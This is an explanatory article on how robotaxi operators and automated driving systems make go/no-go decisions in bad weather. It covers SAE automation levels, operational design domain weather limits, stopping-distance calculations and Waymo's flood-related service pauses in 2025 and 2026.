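# How Self-Driving Cars Decide Whether to Drive in Bad Weather

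## What a go/no-go decision is and who can make it

A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, is carrying a passenger when the rain becomes so heavy that the car's cameras can no longer detect the lane markings. The car can continue, slow down, or pull over and wait. The company that runs it can keep its other cars in service or call them in.

A go/no-go decision is a choice to start, continue, restrict or end driving under the present conditions. Who makes it depends on the kind of car. For driverless cars, the company's staff decide for the fleet and the software decides for each car. In a car with driver assistance, where the system steers and controls speed while a person supervises, the person decides.

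In psychology, a "go/no-go task" is a laboratory test of response inhibition, the ability to suppress a movement. A participant presses a button at one signal and has to hold back at another. The test has no bearing on whether to drive in a storm.

### The levels of automation

Engineers and regulators usually classify these cars on a scale from 0 to 5. SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, defines the scale in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale is useful for weather decisions because it specifies who takes over when the system cannot keep driving.

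| Level | Who drives while the system is on | Who acts when the system cannot go on | Limited to certain conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human driver | Human driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Human driver; the system either steers or controls speed | Human driver | Yes |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the driver supervises | Human driver | Yes |
| 3 | Automated driving system | A person in the car, when the system asks | Yes |
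| 4 | Automated driving system | Automated driving system | Yes |
| 5 | Automated driving system | Automated driving system | No |

"Driver assistance" here means Level 2, which SAE calls "partial driving automation". An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task at Levels 3 to 5. A Level 3 system has a fallback user, who need not watch the road but must take over when the system requests it.

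Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, classifies the robotaxis of the American company Waymo as Level 4. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a short guide in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. So every driverless car now in service should drive only under certain conditions. Even a Level 5 car would not have to drive in all weather, because the standard only requires it to handle conditions a human driver could manage.

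The levels apply to whichever feature is switched on, and one car may have features at several levels. A driver might use a Level 3 feature in a motorway traffic jam and a Level 2 feature on the open road after it. The person or system that decides whether to keep driving in the rain would then change partway through the trip.

SAE International's automation scale does not cover the decision to set off. SAE defines the driving task as steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, and excludes "determining whether, when, and where to travel". A Level 4 label therefore means only that the car can drive the route and bring itself to a stop if necessary. Under the standard, deciding whether to set off in a storm is the job of a dispatcher, the person or company that puts a driverless car into service by switching on its system.

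The dispatcher's choice is limited, because a Level 3 or 4 system should let a person switch it on only in the conditions it was built for. Setting off in bad weather therefore requires a person or company to decide to go and the software to allow it. The standard lists no such restriction among the functions of a Level 2 system, and the driver alone judges when to switch it on and off.

### Operational design domain, fallback and minimal risk condition

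The conditions a self-driving system was built for are called its operational design domain. The manufacturer sets this domain, which covers road types, places, speeds, times of day and weather. One of the standard's examples is a system for motorways with slow traffic, fair weather and good lane markings. The domain's weather limit sets how much rain, fog, snow, ice or water is too much.

Under SAE International's standard, a brief change in the weather during a trip does not necessarily take a car outside its operational design domain. The automated driving system determines when the change is serious enough to require action. The standard gives the example of a Level 3 motorway system that needs visible lane lines. When the lines disappear for a short stretch, the system continues by using its digital map, its other sensors and the car in front, but when they later disappear for longer,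 it prompts the person to take over.

That arrangement is sensible, but it means the software has to use the sensors to work out how badly heavy rain has degraded them. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a safety research programme at the University of York, Hawkins asks developers to demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely inside its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. For weather, detection looks like the hardest of these to demonstrate, because if the car misjudges the fog, nothing obvious would trigger the safe stop.

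Fallback is the response when the system can no longer drive as intended, because something has broken or the car is leaving its operational design domain. At Level 3 the fallback user takes over, and the system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks them to. At Level 4 the system must handle the fallback itself. The standard allows the car to be outside its domain for a short time while it does this. Forbidding it would be impractical, since heavy rain can start before the car has time to park. In practice, a Level 4 car needs some ability to drive in weather it was not designed for, at least long enough to get out of the way.

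A fallback that ends with the car at rest brings it to a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". The car may leave the traffic lane or return to its depot, but stopping in its current lane also meets the definition.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, objects to that generosity in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written after Waymo cars appeared to stop in intersections and live lanes during a power outage in San Francisco. He has pressed for four years for a minimum standard for what counts as a "minimal risk condition". If a car waiting for remote help just pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he argues, it arguably belongs at Level 3, not Level 4. He also reports, with regret, that the term may soon become "mitigated risk condition". "Minimal"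 implies that the car has got its risk about as low as it can, while "mitigated" implies only that the risk is lower than it was, so the new term might cover a car standing in a fast lane in fog.

The new term is not yet in the standard. The latest revision of J3016 that SAE International lists is from April 2021. The technically equivalent standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is also still in its first edition, which the British standards catalogue listed in September 2026 as current and under review. A successor has been in preparation since August 2023, according to DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of the German standards institute.

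The United Nations has moved faster. Its forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving systems in June 2026, according to the motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). A draft amendment to the global technical regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' database entry *ADS*, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". Readers of official documents will probably see both terms for some years.

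### Four moments of decision

The go/no-go decision for a driverless fleet is spread over four moments, which differ in who decides and how much time they have.

1. At design, long before any particular storm, the manufacturer sets the operational design domain and with it the weather limit. Engineers have months and plenty of test data, but they know nothing about the weather on the day of the trip.
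2. On the day, the company's staff decide for the fleet. With a forecast of heavy rain they may run the service as usual, restrict it to some roads or areas, or call a service pause, which means that they stop carrying passengers in an area for a time.
3. On the road, the automated driving system decides for one car, in seconds, from what its sensors pick up. This is the decision facing the robotaxi in the downpour.
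4. After a stop or a pause, someone or something has to decide that driving can begin again.

A weak decision at one stage leaves more work for the next. If the weather limit is vague, the staff have little to compare the forecast with. If they send the cars out under a doubtful forecast, each car has to handle a problem that one person could have settled for all of them before they left. A remote assistant, who responds to a car's requests for help from a distance but does not steer or brake, cannot take on this work as easily. SAE International treats that role as separate from deciding when a trip begins, even when one employee does both jobs.

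The decision to resume tends to get the least attention. In 2019 Waymo wrote that its cars would detect a sudden extreme change in the weather, such as a snowstorm, and "come to a safe stop until conditions improve". Waymo was describing what it intended to build and gave no test results. It also didn't specify who judges whether conditions have improved, or by what measure. The standard's definitions only partly settle this. A Level 4 system may switch itself off once it has reached a minimal risk condition, and switching it on again would then be a new dispatch, which the company decides. If the system stays on, the definitions don't seem to prevent the software from driving off by itself when the rain eases.

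### Lost visibility and lost grip

Bad weather can shorten a car's detection range, the distance at which its sensors reliably find an object or hazard, and reduce the grip of its tyres. Hawkins similarly separates limits on a vehicle's understanding of its surroundings from limits on its ability to act. He gives longer stopping distances on water or ice as an example of the second.

Some arithmetic shows how independent they are. Once the brakes are on, a car on a level road needs a distance of roughly

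$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

to stop, where $v$ is its speed, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, a number for tyre grip. Suppose that $\mu$ is 0.7 on dry asphalt and 0.1 on ice, which are round figures for illustration.

A car travelling at 100 km/h on a dry road has full grip and can brake to a halt in about 56 metres. If fog cuts its detection range to 40 metres, it will hit a stationary obstacle even after detecting it correctly. At 50 km/h the braking distance drops to about 14 metres, so the same fog is much less dangerous.

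Black ice on a clear night is the reverse case. The sensors may pick out objects 200 metres away, but at 50 km/h the car needs about 98 metres to stop, seven times the dry figure. It cannot stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead, yet a check on visibility alone would pass the road as safe.

A downpour usually reduces both visibility and grip, but the two problems have different remedies. Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) can help when a camera's view is poor, and Waymo presented visibility as the limitation where self-driving cars could improve on human eyes. In the same post, Waymo conceded that self-driving cars and human drivers share the physical limits of the vehicle itself. An extra sensor can at best warn a car about ice, because it does not improve the tyres' grip.

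### How human drivers fare in the same weather

A robotaxi driving in rain should be compared with human drivers in rain, because they also do worse in rain than in sunshine. According to current US government figures in the Federal Highway Administration's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*, about 745,000 crashes happened in bad weather in an average year from 2019 to 2023, 12 percent of all motor vehicle crashes. They injured about 268,000 people and killed 3,807, or 9 percent of all road deaths.

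Rain accounts for 77 percent of the weather-related crashes. Fog, smoke, blowing snow and other causes of low visibility account for only 4 percent of the crashes but 13 percent of the deaths. That is about 15 deaths per thousand crashes in low visibility, compared with about 5 in rain.

These shares of crashes do not by themselves show that a mile driven in the rain is more dangerous than a dry one, because that comparison also requires knowing how much driving people do in bad weather. FHWA estimates that bad weather affects freight traffic 4.6 percent of the time. If that held for all traffic, which is a large assumption, bad weather would have more than twice its proportionate share of crashes. Bad weather probably does make driving more dangerous, but the size of the effect is a guess.

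The 12 percent also misses the black-ice case, because it counts only what is in the air at the time of the crash. An older edition, FHWA's *How Do Weather Events Impact Roads?*, also counted slick pavement and put the share at 22 percent of crashes for 2005 to 2014. The two editions cover different years, so the change of definition may not explain the whole gap, but it is a good reason not to treat the lower figure as a great improvement in safety. Anyone comparing a robotaxi's record with that of human drivers needs to know which definition the human figure uses.

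Human drivers also make go/no-go decisions in bad weather. According to FHWA, average motorway speeds fall by 3 to 16 percent in heavy rain and by 5 to 40 percent in heavy snow. Traffic on main urban roads can fall by 15 to 30 percent, presumably in part because some people decide to stay at home.

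## Setting the weather limits before any trip

Before any trip, the engineers who build an automated driving system have to write down how much rain is too much for it to drive in, whereas a human driver can judge a storm by looking through the windscreen.

The vocabulary for such limits comes mostly from standards bodies. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), is the international standard for describing an operational design domain. It drew on *PAS 1883:2020* (2020), a specification from the British Standards Institution (BSI). BSI has since replaced that specification with *Operational design domain* (2025), a guide to applying the ISO standard. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an American industry group, wrote a similar lexicon for driverless fleets, *Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020).

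None of these documents fixes a limit. They supply units and categories, and ISO leaves the boundary itself to the manufacturer's discretion.

### Rain, snow, fog and road surface

ISO lists air temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall as weather attributes, and puts airborne particles (including fog) and light under separate headings. BSI's 2020 specification and AVSC's lexicon divide several of these into bands.

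| Condition | BSI, 2020 specification | AVSC |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, in mm per hour | Light: below 2.5; moderate: 2.5 to 7.6; heavy: 7.6 to 50; violent: 50 to 100; cloudburst: above 100 | Light: below 2.5; moderate: 2.6 to 7.6; heavy: above 7.6 |
| Snow, by visibility | Light: above 1 km; moderate: 0.5 to 1 km; heavy: below 0.5 km | The same |
| Fog, by visibility | No bands; optical range in metres | Five grades, from above 1,609 m (grade 1) to below 61 m (grade 5) |
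| Road surface | Wet, standing water, flooded, snow, icy, contaminated | Dry, damp, wet, snow-covered, icy, sand and gravel, leaves |

The rain bands are in millimetres per hour, and such a figure means little without its averaging period. If rain falls at 60 mm/h for one minute and then stops for nine, the ten-minute average is 6 mm/h. That counts as moderate rain, even though a car on that road may have driven through violent rain. BSI therefore requires developers to state the time interval and the area behind any rainfall figure. The area matters because rain can vary over tens of metres as well as within seconds, so the rain at the car may be much heavier than a gauge or weather radar reading. The scope of BSI's 2025 guide, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain over space and time.

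BSI defines its snow bands by how far a person can see through the falling snow, because snowfall rates are hard to measure. It concedes that the harm may come more directly from snow building up on surfaces. Light snow that falls all night can bury the lane markings and leave the road slippery the next morning, when a limit based only on falling snow would allow the cars to drive because the sky is clear.

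For fog, BSI uses the meteorological optical range, the distance over which the air dims a lamp's beam to 5 percent of its original strength. BSI notes that ordinary visibility depends on human perception and applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. Lidar is at a further disadvantage because its light must travel out and back. If fog dimmed the laser as much as the lamp's beam, only 0.25 percent of the light (5 percent of 5 percent) would survive the trip to an object at that distance and back.

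The vocabulary is weakest on road surface. BSI and AVSC both describe it with words like "wet" and "icy" but don't assign those words friction coefficients. AVSC also warns that a car's vision system may be unable to detect black ice.

### Writing the limit down

Under ISO's rules, if the definition uses a broad term, the domain includes every category under that term. A manufacturer that lists "rainfall" without qualification claims that its system can drive in every class of rain. If the system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm/h, the definition has to give that figure.

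Limits can also depend on one another. ISO gives the example of a system that may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry and 40 km/h when it rains. A limit can also include a duration, such as allowing the car to continue through up to two minutes of heavy rain. At 40 km/h a car covers about 1.3 km in two minutes, so it could drive through a short cloudburst without stopping.

A checklist with "yes" beside both motorways and rain cannot show that a car may use motorways only when it isn't raining. BSI's example adds a plain-language sentence to state this restriction. BSI also asks developers to consider combinations such as heavy rain with a strong breeze.

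ASAM, an association that writes data formats for the car industry, has drafted a machine-readable format for these definitions, called OpenODD. ASAM wants every boundary in the format to be binary, so that a condition is either inside or outside the domain. Software needs that kind of answer, and so does anyone who later has to determine whether a car broke its limit. But ASAM accepts that no list of conditions can be complete. BSI, for example, mentions hail and freezing rain only as optional additions. If a company treats whatever its definition doesn't forbid as allowed, its cars could be free to drive in freezing rain just because nobody listed it. For weather, it is safer to treat anything unlisted as outside the domain.

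A usable limit might read as follows, with invented figures: "The car may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry conditions and up to 40 km/h in rain of at most 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute at the nearest gauge. It may not drive on snow or ice, or in any weather not listed here." A dispatcher could apply most of this from a desk. The car could enforce the speeds, but it would need to receive the gauge reading or estimate the rain itself. ISO requires definitions that allow the system to detect whether it is still within them. It also calls for monitoring that predicts an approaching boundary early enough for the system to respond.

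### Stopping distance and detection range

Physics restricts the weather limits a manufacturer can choose, because a car that cannot stop within the distance its sensors cover is driving too fast for the conditions.

Suppose that an obstacle appears at the edge of the detection range, $D$. For a reaction time $t$ the car continues at its full speed $v$ and covers a distance $vt$. It then needs the braking distance $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is again the friction coefficient. The car stops in time only if

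$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} \le D$$

Solving for the speed gives the highest speed at which this holds:

$$v_{\max} = \mu g\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2D}{\mu g}} - t\right)$$

The table uses a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, which has to cover detection, the software's decision and the brakes' response. The friction coefficients are illustrative, since real values vary with the tyres, surface and temperature.

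| Friction coefficient | Stopping distance at 40 mph (64 km/h) | Highest speed with 50 m detection range | Highest speed with 100 m detection range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (dry asphalt) | 32 m | 51 mph | 76 mph |
| 0.4 (slippery wet road) | 50 m | 40 mph | 58 mph |
| 0.1 (ice) | 172 m | 21 mph | 30 mph |

At 40 mph the car covers about 9 metres before it begins to brake. That is more than a quarter of its stopping distance on dry asphalt but only about a twentieth on ice, so a faster computer shortens the stopping distance on ice very little. Doubling the sensors' detection range from 50 to 100 metres raises the highest speed from which the car can stop within that range on ice only from 21 to 30 mph, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

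The same calculation shows how coarse some published bands are. AVSC's thickest grade of fog covers every visibility from 61 metres down to zero. If a car's sensors reached exactly as far as human sight, its highest speed on a dry road would be about 57 mph at 61 metres of visibility and 20 mph at 10 metres. A company that allowed "grade 5 fog" without a speed limit would therefore be setting almost no limit on driving in fog.

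The inequality is a minimum requirement for a straight, level road with a stationary obstacle. On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes, and the effective friction coefficient is roughly the actual coefficient minus the gradient. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, a 5 percent downhill slope halves the available braking and doubles the braking distance. If the slope were steeper than 10 percent, the car could not stop on the same ice.

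Cornering also uses grip. On a flat bend with a radius of 100 metres, cornering at 40 mph requires a friction coefficient of about 0.33. If the available coefficient is 0.4, only about 0.23 is left for braking at first, because cornering and braking forces act at right angles.

Other traffic also affects the limits. A distance that is long enough to stop for a fallen branch is too short for an oncoming car in the wrong lane, because that car is also closing the gap. Hard braking can also cause a rear-end collision if the following driver has less grip or less warning. Driverless trucks need separate figures because air brakes take time to build up pressure and truck tyres usually grip less than car tyres.

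The formula's most serious omission is objects that the sensors miss altogether. The detection range $D$ also varies by object. In the rain, a system may detect a parked van at 100 metres but a pedestrian in dark clothes only at 40. A manufacturer that puts the van's range into the formula will get a reassuring answer that doesn't hold for the pedestrian.

### Fixed thresholds

The simplest way to set a limit is to work out what the car needs and exclude the conditions in which it falls short. In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri do this for a motorway system. They read the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping as requiring a forward detection range of at least 150 metres at 130 km/h. In a driving simulator, a single roof-mounted camera could detect another vehicle up to 204.8 metres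 away by day but only 135.0 metres away at night, so they ruled out driving at night.

The paper's ban covers speeds "up to" 130 km/h, which is broader than its evidence supports. The regulation sets different minimum ranges for different speeds, and the paper compares the camera only with the minimum for 130 km/h. A lower speed limit at night might have been enough. The paper also leaves rain and fog to the manufacturers, so it demonstrates the method without producing any weather limit.

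Under the stopping-distance formula, a car travelling at 130 km/h with the same half-second reaction time needs about 113 metres to stop on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and about 184 metres on a slippery road with a coefficient of 0.4. A sensor that just meets the required range of 150 metres therefore detects an obstacle early enough for the car to stop with room to spare on the dry road, but too late on the slippery one. A manufacturer that takes a detection range from a regulation still has to check that it is long enough for the road grip the car will have.

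The main advantage of a fixed threshold is that a dispatcher can compare it, say a rainfall limit of 7.6 mm/h, with the forecast, and an investigator can compare it with the weather record afterwards. But separate thresholds don't account for combined conditions. A car that can handle moderate rain or darkness alone might still fail when it rains in the dark.

### An accepted level of risk

An alternative is to decide how much risk is acceptable and let the limits follow from that. Lee and colleagues proposed such an approach, which, as Eichenseer and colleagues summarise it, uses statistical data and a preset risk threshold. A patent document, *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain*, describes a calculation of this kind. For each route, the company adds up the risk from every type of object that the car may meet there:

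$$R = \sum_i S_i \times E_i \times F_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the severity of a failure to react properly to object type $i$, $E_i$ is how common that object is on the route, and $F_i$ is the likelihood that the system fails to react properly to it. Weather affects the calculation through $F_i$, which the company estimates separately for different conditions. A combination of roads and weather belongs in the domain only if its riskiest route stays below the threshold.

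Suppose heavy rain makes the system ten times as likely to fail to react to a cyclist. The cyclist term in the sum then grows tenfold. This may push a city-centre route full of cyclists over the threshold, while a ring road with hardly any cyclists stays under it. The company could keep operating on the ring road in the same rain, which a single citywide threshold would not allow.

The inventors present this as an improvement on common practice. They say companies choose an area for business reasons, test in it with safety drivers, and then claim the whole area as the operational design domain, however often those drivers had to intervene. They cite safety reports from GM, Ford and Waymo in support. Their account is weak evidence of how those companies work, because patent applicants have an interest in making earlier methods look poor. The criticism is still a good reason to ask any operator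 whether test results ever led it to remove something from its domain.

The hard part is estimating $F_i$ for rare weather. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, a company needs roughly 30,000 independent encounters without a single failure. A large fleet could record that many encounters with cyclists in sunshine, but recording them in cloudbursts could take years, and the value of simulated encounters depends on how realistic the simulated rain is. Someone also has to choose the threshold, which the patent suggests could be an expected loss in dollars. The calculation can make that choice explicit, but it cannot show that a given loss is acceptable to the people who share the road.

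### Limits learned from data

Engineers can also derive the limits from records of the conditions in which a system has operated. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) argues that experts can often state a sensible range for each condition but find the interactions between conditions almost impossible to specify in advance. The paper gives weather as an example.

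Their method treats each recorded set of acceptable conditions as a point in a space with one dimension per condition. Around every point they place a function, $\alpha_i$, which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new set of conditions $x$ they combine these values:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

If two recorded points give values of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give 0, the total is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The new conditions count as inside the domain if the total reaches a set threshold. If the total is too high for conditions already known to be unacceptable, the method shrinks the functions responsible until the total is low enough.

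Suppose the driving records include heavy rain by day and light rain at night. Separate thresholds for rainfall and daylight would also permit heavy rain at night, since each value is within its own range. The learned limit would probably exclude it, because no record is close to that combination.

That caution is the best argument for the method, but Christensen and colleagues tested it on synthetic data and an aviation case, so there is no evidence from roads yet. The method also relies on someone having sorted the records correctly. If a car drove through a snowstorm without crashing, the record of the trip doesn't show whether it was safe or lucky. Developers must also still use their judgement to set the threshold, which depends partly on how often they are willing to exclude acceptable conditions by mistake.

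Road data show that weather matters together with the road itself. Eichenseer and colleagues cite field tests in the Netherlands in which weather, lane width and street lighting could all significantly affect a lane-keeping system. For a fleet operator, learned limits currently seem most useful for finding dangerous combinations, which engineers can then turn into rules a dispatcher can read.

### Weather readings and what defeats the software

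Companies usually express their weather limits in quantities that a weather station can measure, such as millimetres of rain per hour, but those may not be the quantities that make the software fail. The same rainfall rate affects a camera differently depending on drop size, spray from lorries, glare from the wet road and dirt on the lens.

AVSC says that "moderate rain" in a company's description is a proxy for how much the rain obstructs the sensors and how that affects the whole system. It does not mean that the car measures rainfall as it drives. AVSC also wants the system to be able to identify or infer the conditions that define its domain, since a Level 4 car is responsible for staying inside it. These two positions are compatible only if the company has established how rainfall affects the detection range of its own sensors. Otherwise, the car's actual behaviour could differ from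 the published limit without anyone noticing.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in aircraft software that finds a runway in camera images during landing. Limits on weather or position do not always match the limits within which the image-recognition model works reliably. A model can fail on an image taken in permitted conditions, even one that resembles its training data, and it can succeed on some images unlike anything in that data. The researchers therefore recommend separate checks on the operating conditions, on how unusual the input is, and on signs that the model is failing.

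So staying within the weather limit is weak evidence that a car's software is working well. The limit is still useful because staff can apply it before a trip, when there is no sensor data from the road yet. But it needs a safety margin, and the car needs other ways to detect that its perception is getting worse.

### Different limits for different cities and cars

A weather limit applies to a particular system, but how much it matters depends on where that system operates. ISO separates the operational design domain from the "target operational domain", the real conditions in the place where a company wants to operate. A ban on driving in snow would hardly affect a robotaxi service in Phoenix, but in Denver it would take the cars off the road repeatedly every winter.

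Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026 while it was still testing in snow, so the launch doesn't show that snow is within the limits of its passenger service. A company can enter a snowy city with a system that handles the dry months and pause service when it snows, provided that it recognises the snow in time. Before offering driverless service in snow, it would have to decide that the evidence from its snow tests is good enough.

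For this reason, AVSC recommends building the domain from the bottom up. The company first maps the specific routes, then records local features such as streets that tend to flood, and only then compares them with what its system can do. Two cities with the same rainfall could have different limits if one has poor drains.

The limits also depend on the car's hardware. When Eichenseer and colleagues added lidar to their simulated camera, the detection range at night rose from 135.0 to 193.4 metres. This exceeded the required 150 metres and removed the reason for excluding night driving. An operator that runs two generations of car in one city may therefore need two sets of limits, because a dispatcher who applied the newer car's limit to the older one would send it outside its domain. Software updates can also widen or narrow the limits. ISO expects testing inside the domain, across its boundary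 and outside it, where the system should not switch on, and it makes sense to repeat those tests after a major change.

AVSC argues that no third party can determine a system's complete operational design domain by testing it, so manufacturers must describe it in enough detail for customers, regulators and road authorities. But its guidance is voluntary and allows the level of detail to vary with the audience, so a company can follow it and tell the public only that its cars operate in "moderate rain". Passengers can learn from such a label roughly when to expect a ride, which is the purpose AVSC gives for it. AVSC cautions that these labels may not be suitable for judging afterwards how a system should have behaved, so an investigator would need the company's internal figures.

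## Deciding whether to send the cars out

On a stormy morning, the staff of a robotaxi company have to apply its weather limit to hundreds of cars at once. They often have to do this before the rain arrives, because a fleet takes time to leave the streets. If they take the cars off the road early too often, people who rely on them lose their transport unnecessarily.

Most of the public evidence about these decisions comes from Waymo, which announces its pauses in its app and explains them briefly to reporters.

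### Forecasts, alerts and live reports

Waymo monitors forecasts, official alerts and live weather conditions, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). A forecast can come days ahead but usually covers a whole region. In the United States, the National Weather Service issues a flash flood watch when conditions favour flash flooding, and a flash flood warning when flooding is imminent or has begun. Staff who wait for a warning instead of acting on a watch will have fewer false alarms but less time to bring the cars in.

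The live reports come partly from the cars. Waymo's *What's in the forecast* describes each car as a mobile weather station, with software that classifies the weather from raindrops on the sensor windows and from the way fog and rain alter the sensor data. Waymo's engineers combined these data with readings from dedicated visibility sensors to produce a numerical measure of visibility. With readings from many cars, the company can map fog moving in from the Pacific and detect drizzle that local weather radar misses.

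Waymo built the map because weather stations are often in the wrong places. Most are at airports, and the weather at San Francisco's airport can differ significantly from the weather in the city's Sunset district. Another station, on a mountain at 3,553 feet, is too high to measure the fog the cars drive through, because most Bay Area clouds are between 1,500 and 2,500 feet.

Waymo's account gives no accuracy figures, and it covers fog and rain but not the depth of water on a road. Cars could report that rain is getting heavier before a street floods, but they may not detect the flood itself until one of them drives into it.

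### Full service, partial service or a pause

Staff who expect bad weather can keep the full service, run fewer cars, close some streets or zones, lower the cars' top speed, or pause the service. Waymo has publicly described using most of these options. It told AccuWeather that its cars can handle heavy rain, that it may pause service during intense rain or when flash flooding is possible, and that it was limiting access to areas where flash floods could occur. In May 2026 it took its cars off all freeways because of problems in construction zones but continued to serve ordinary streets. In its statements about the storms of 2025 and 2026, Waymo did not mention lowering speeds across the fleet.

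Running half as many cars should roughly halve the number that encounter a flooded street, but each ride is still as risky because the roads are the same. Keeping cars off streets that flood makes each ride safer, if the company knows which streets those are.

A pause takes time to carry out. Suppose that staff need 10 minutes to decide, the longest trip under way has 30 minutes left, and the drive from its destination to the depot takes 20 minutes. The last car then parks an hour after the information that prompted the pause. If that information was an alert issued 20 minutes before the streets flooded, some cars will still be on the road up to 40 minutes after the flooding starts.

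The company can save time by ending trips early, but then it has to find somewhere safe and dry to let people out. AccuWeather reports that on 20 May 2026 a Waymo car drove Rachael Knudsen, a reporter for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, through flooded roads several times and then left her stranded. Waymo has not publicly explained how it chooses between finishing a trip and cutting it short.

The company also doesn't disclose what rainfall rate or chance of flooding triggers a pause, which streets it closes, or who has the authority to stop the fleet. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a particular pause followed a written rule or somebody's judgement on the day.

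### Christmas Day 2025: pausing on a warning

Waymo paused its San Francisco Bay Area service on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning issued early that morning, the company told the local television station KTVU (*Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). The notice in its app gave the warning as the only reason. Service resumed the same day, according to a spokesperson in Guessing Headlights' *Another Week, Another Pause*.

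KTVU reported that a flash flood watch was still in effect until 10 p.m. the next day, so Waymo was willing to carry passengers under a watch, at least on that occasion, but not under a warning.

Staff can apply such a rule without interpreting the weather themselves, and anyone can check afterwards whether they followed it. Its weakness is that the pause can't come before the warning.

### Atlanta, 20 May 2026: a flood before the alert

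During a storm on 20 May 2026, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded street in Midtown Atlanta and stopped in deep water. Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any warning or advisory, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. The company had already refined its procedures for extreme weather after a flood in San Antonio swept away another empty car in April.

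If Waymo's timing is right, no alert had been issued before the incident, so even strictly following a rule to wait for alerts could not have prevented it.

Even a punctual alert covers a much larger area than one street. Whether that street floods depends on details such as a dip in the road or a blocked drain. Suppose that a city has 200 low spots and that a storm gives each a 1 percent chance of flooding. If the spots flooded independently, the chance that at least one would flood is

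$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

Forecasters may be fairly sure that some street in a city will flood without knowing which one. The same cloudburst tends to flood several spots together, so the chance that at least one street floods is lower than if each flooded independently. The choice is still difficult, because closing one street requires local knowledge that a regional forecast doesn't contain, and pausing service across the whole city cancels many trips that would have avoided flooding.

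Waiting makes the location clearer, but it also uses up the time needed to bring the cars in. Staff therefore have to act on a probability. A simple rule from decision theory is to pause when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

where $p$ is the probability of dangerous flooding, $C$ is the cost of a pause and $L$ is the harm that the pause would prevent if the flooding came. If the harm is 20 times the cost, the company should pause whenever the chance exceeds 5 percent. Near that threshold, about 19 pauses in 20 will turn out to have been unnecessary. A pause followed by a dry day is thus weak evidence of a bad decision.

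In Atlanta, Waymo could instead have paused service whenever thunderstorms were forecast, but it would have lost many more days of service. A less disruptive rule would have been to close known low-lying streets as soon as the cars measured intense rain, without waiting for the Weather Service. That might have kept the car out of the water, but only if the street was on the list and the rain reached other cars first.

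### How the May pause spread

After the Atlanta flood, Waymo removed its cars from the city's streets. It also began pausing service elsewhere based on forecasts. A spokesperson told CBS News that the company was acting "out of an abundance of caution" in Texas, where the severe weather had not yet arrived.

News reports differ on how many cities Waymo's pauses affected. Quartz (2026) named three for 21 May. The Bloomberg report in TTNews, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, added Austin, as well as San Antonio, where Waymo had stopped in late April. *Waymo robotaxis' weather challenges prompt service pause in four cities* (Alvarez, 2026) left Austin out. By 25 May the total was six, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

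| Date in May 2026 | Cities counted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Atlanta, Dallas, Houston | Quartz |
| 21 May | Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio | TTNews |
| 22 May | Atlanta, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio | Alvarez |
| 22 May | Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio | CBS News |
| 25 May | Six, which AccuWeather lists as the five above and Nashville | Semafor |

The pause spread, but that doesn't explain every difference between the counts, because one count of four came after a count of five. Some reporters may not have known about Austin yet.

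The end of the pause is less well documented. Waymo gave no dates in advance. When AccuWeather listed the six cities, the company said service had already resumed in some of them but did not say which. By then, San Antonio had been without service for about a month, so "pause" referred to both a precaution against a few days of storms and a much longer closure after an accident.

### November 2026: pausing on a forecast

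Waymo did not always pause early after May. On 18 November a storm brought San Francisco 2.31 inches of rain, close to the city's average for all of November, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had watched the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it paused service only after 11 a.m. At least five cars got stuck in flooded streets during the storm. Service resumed the next morning.

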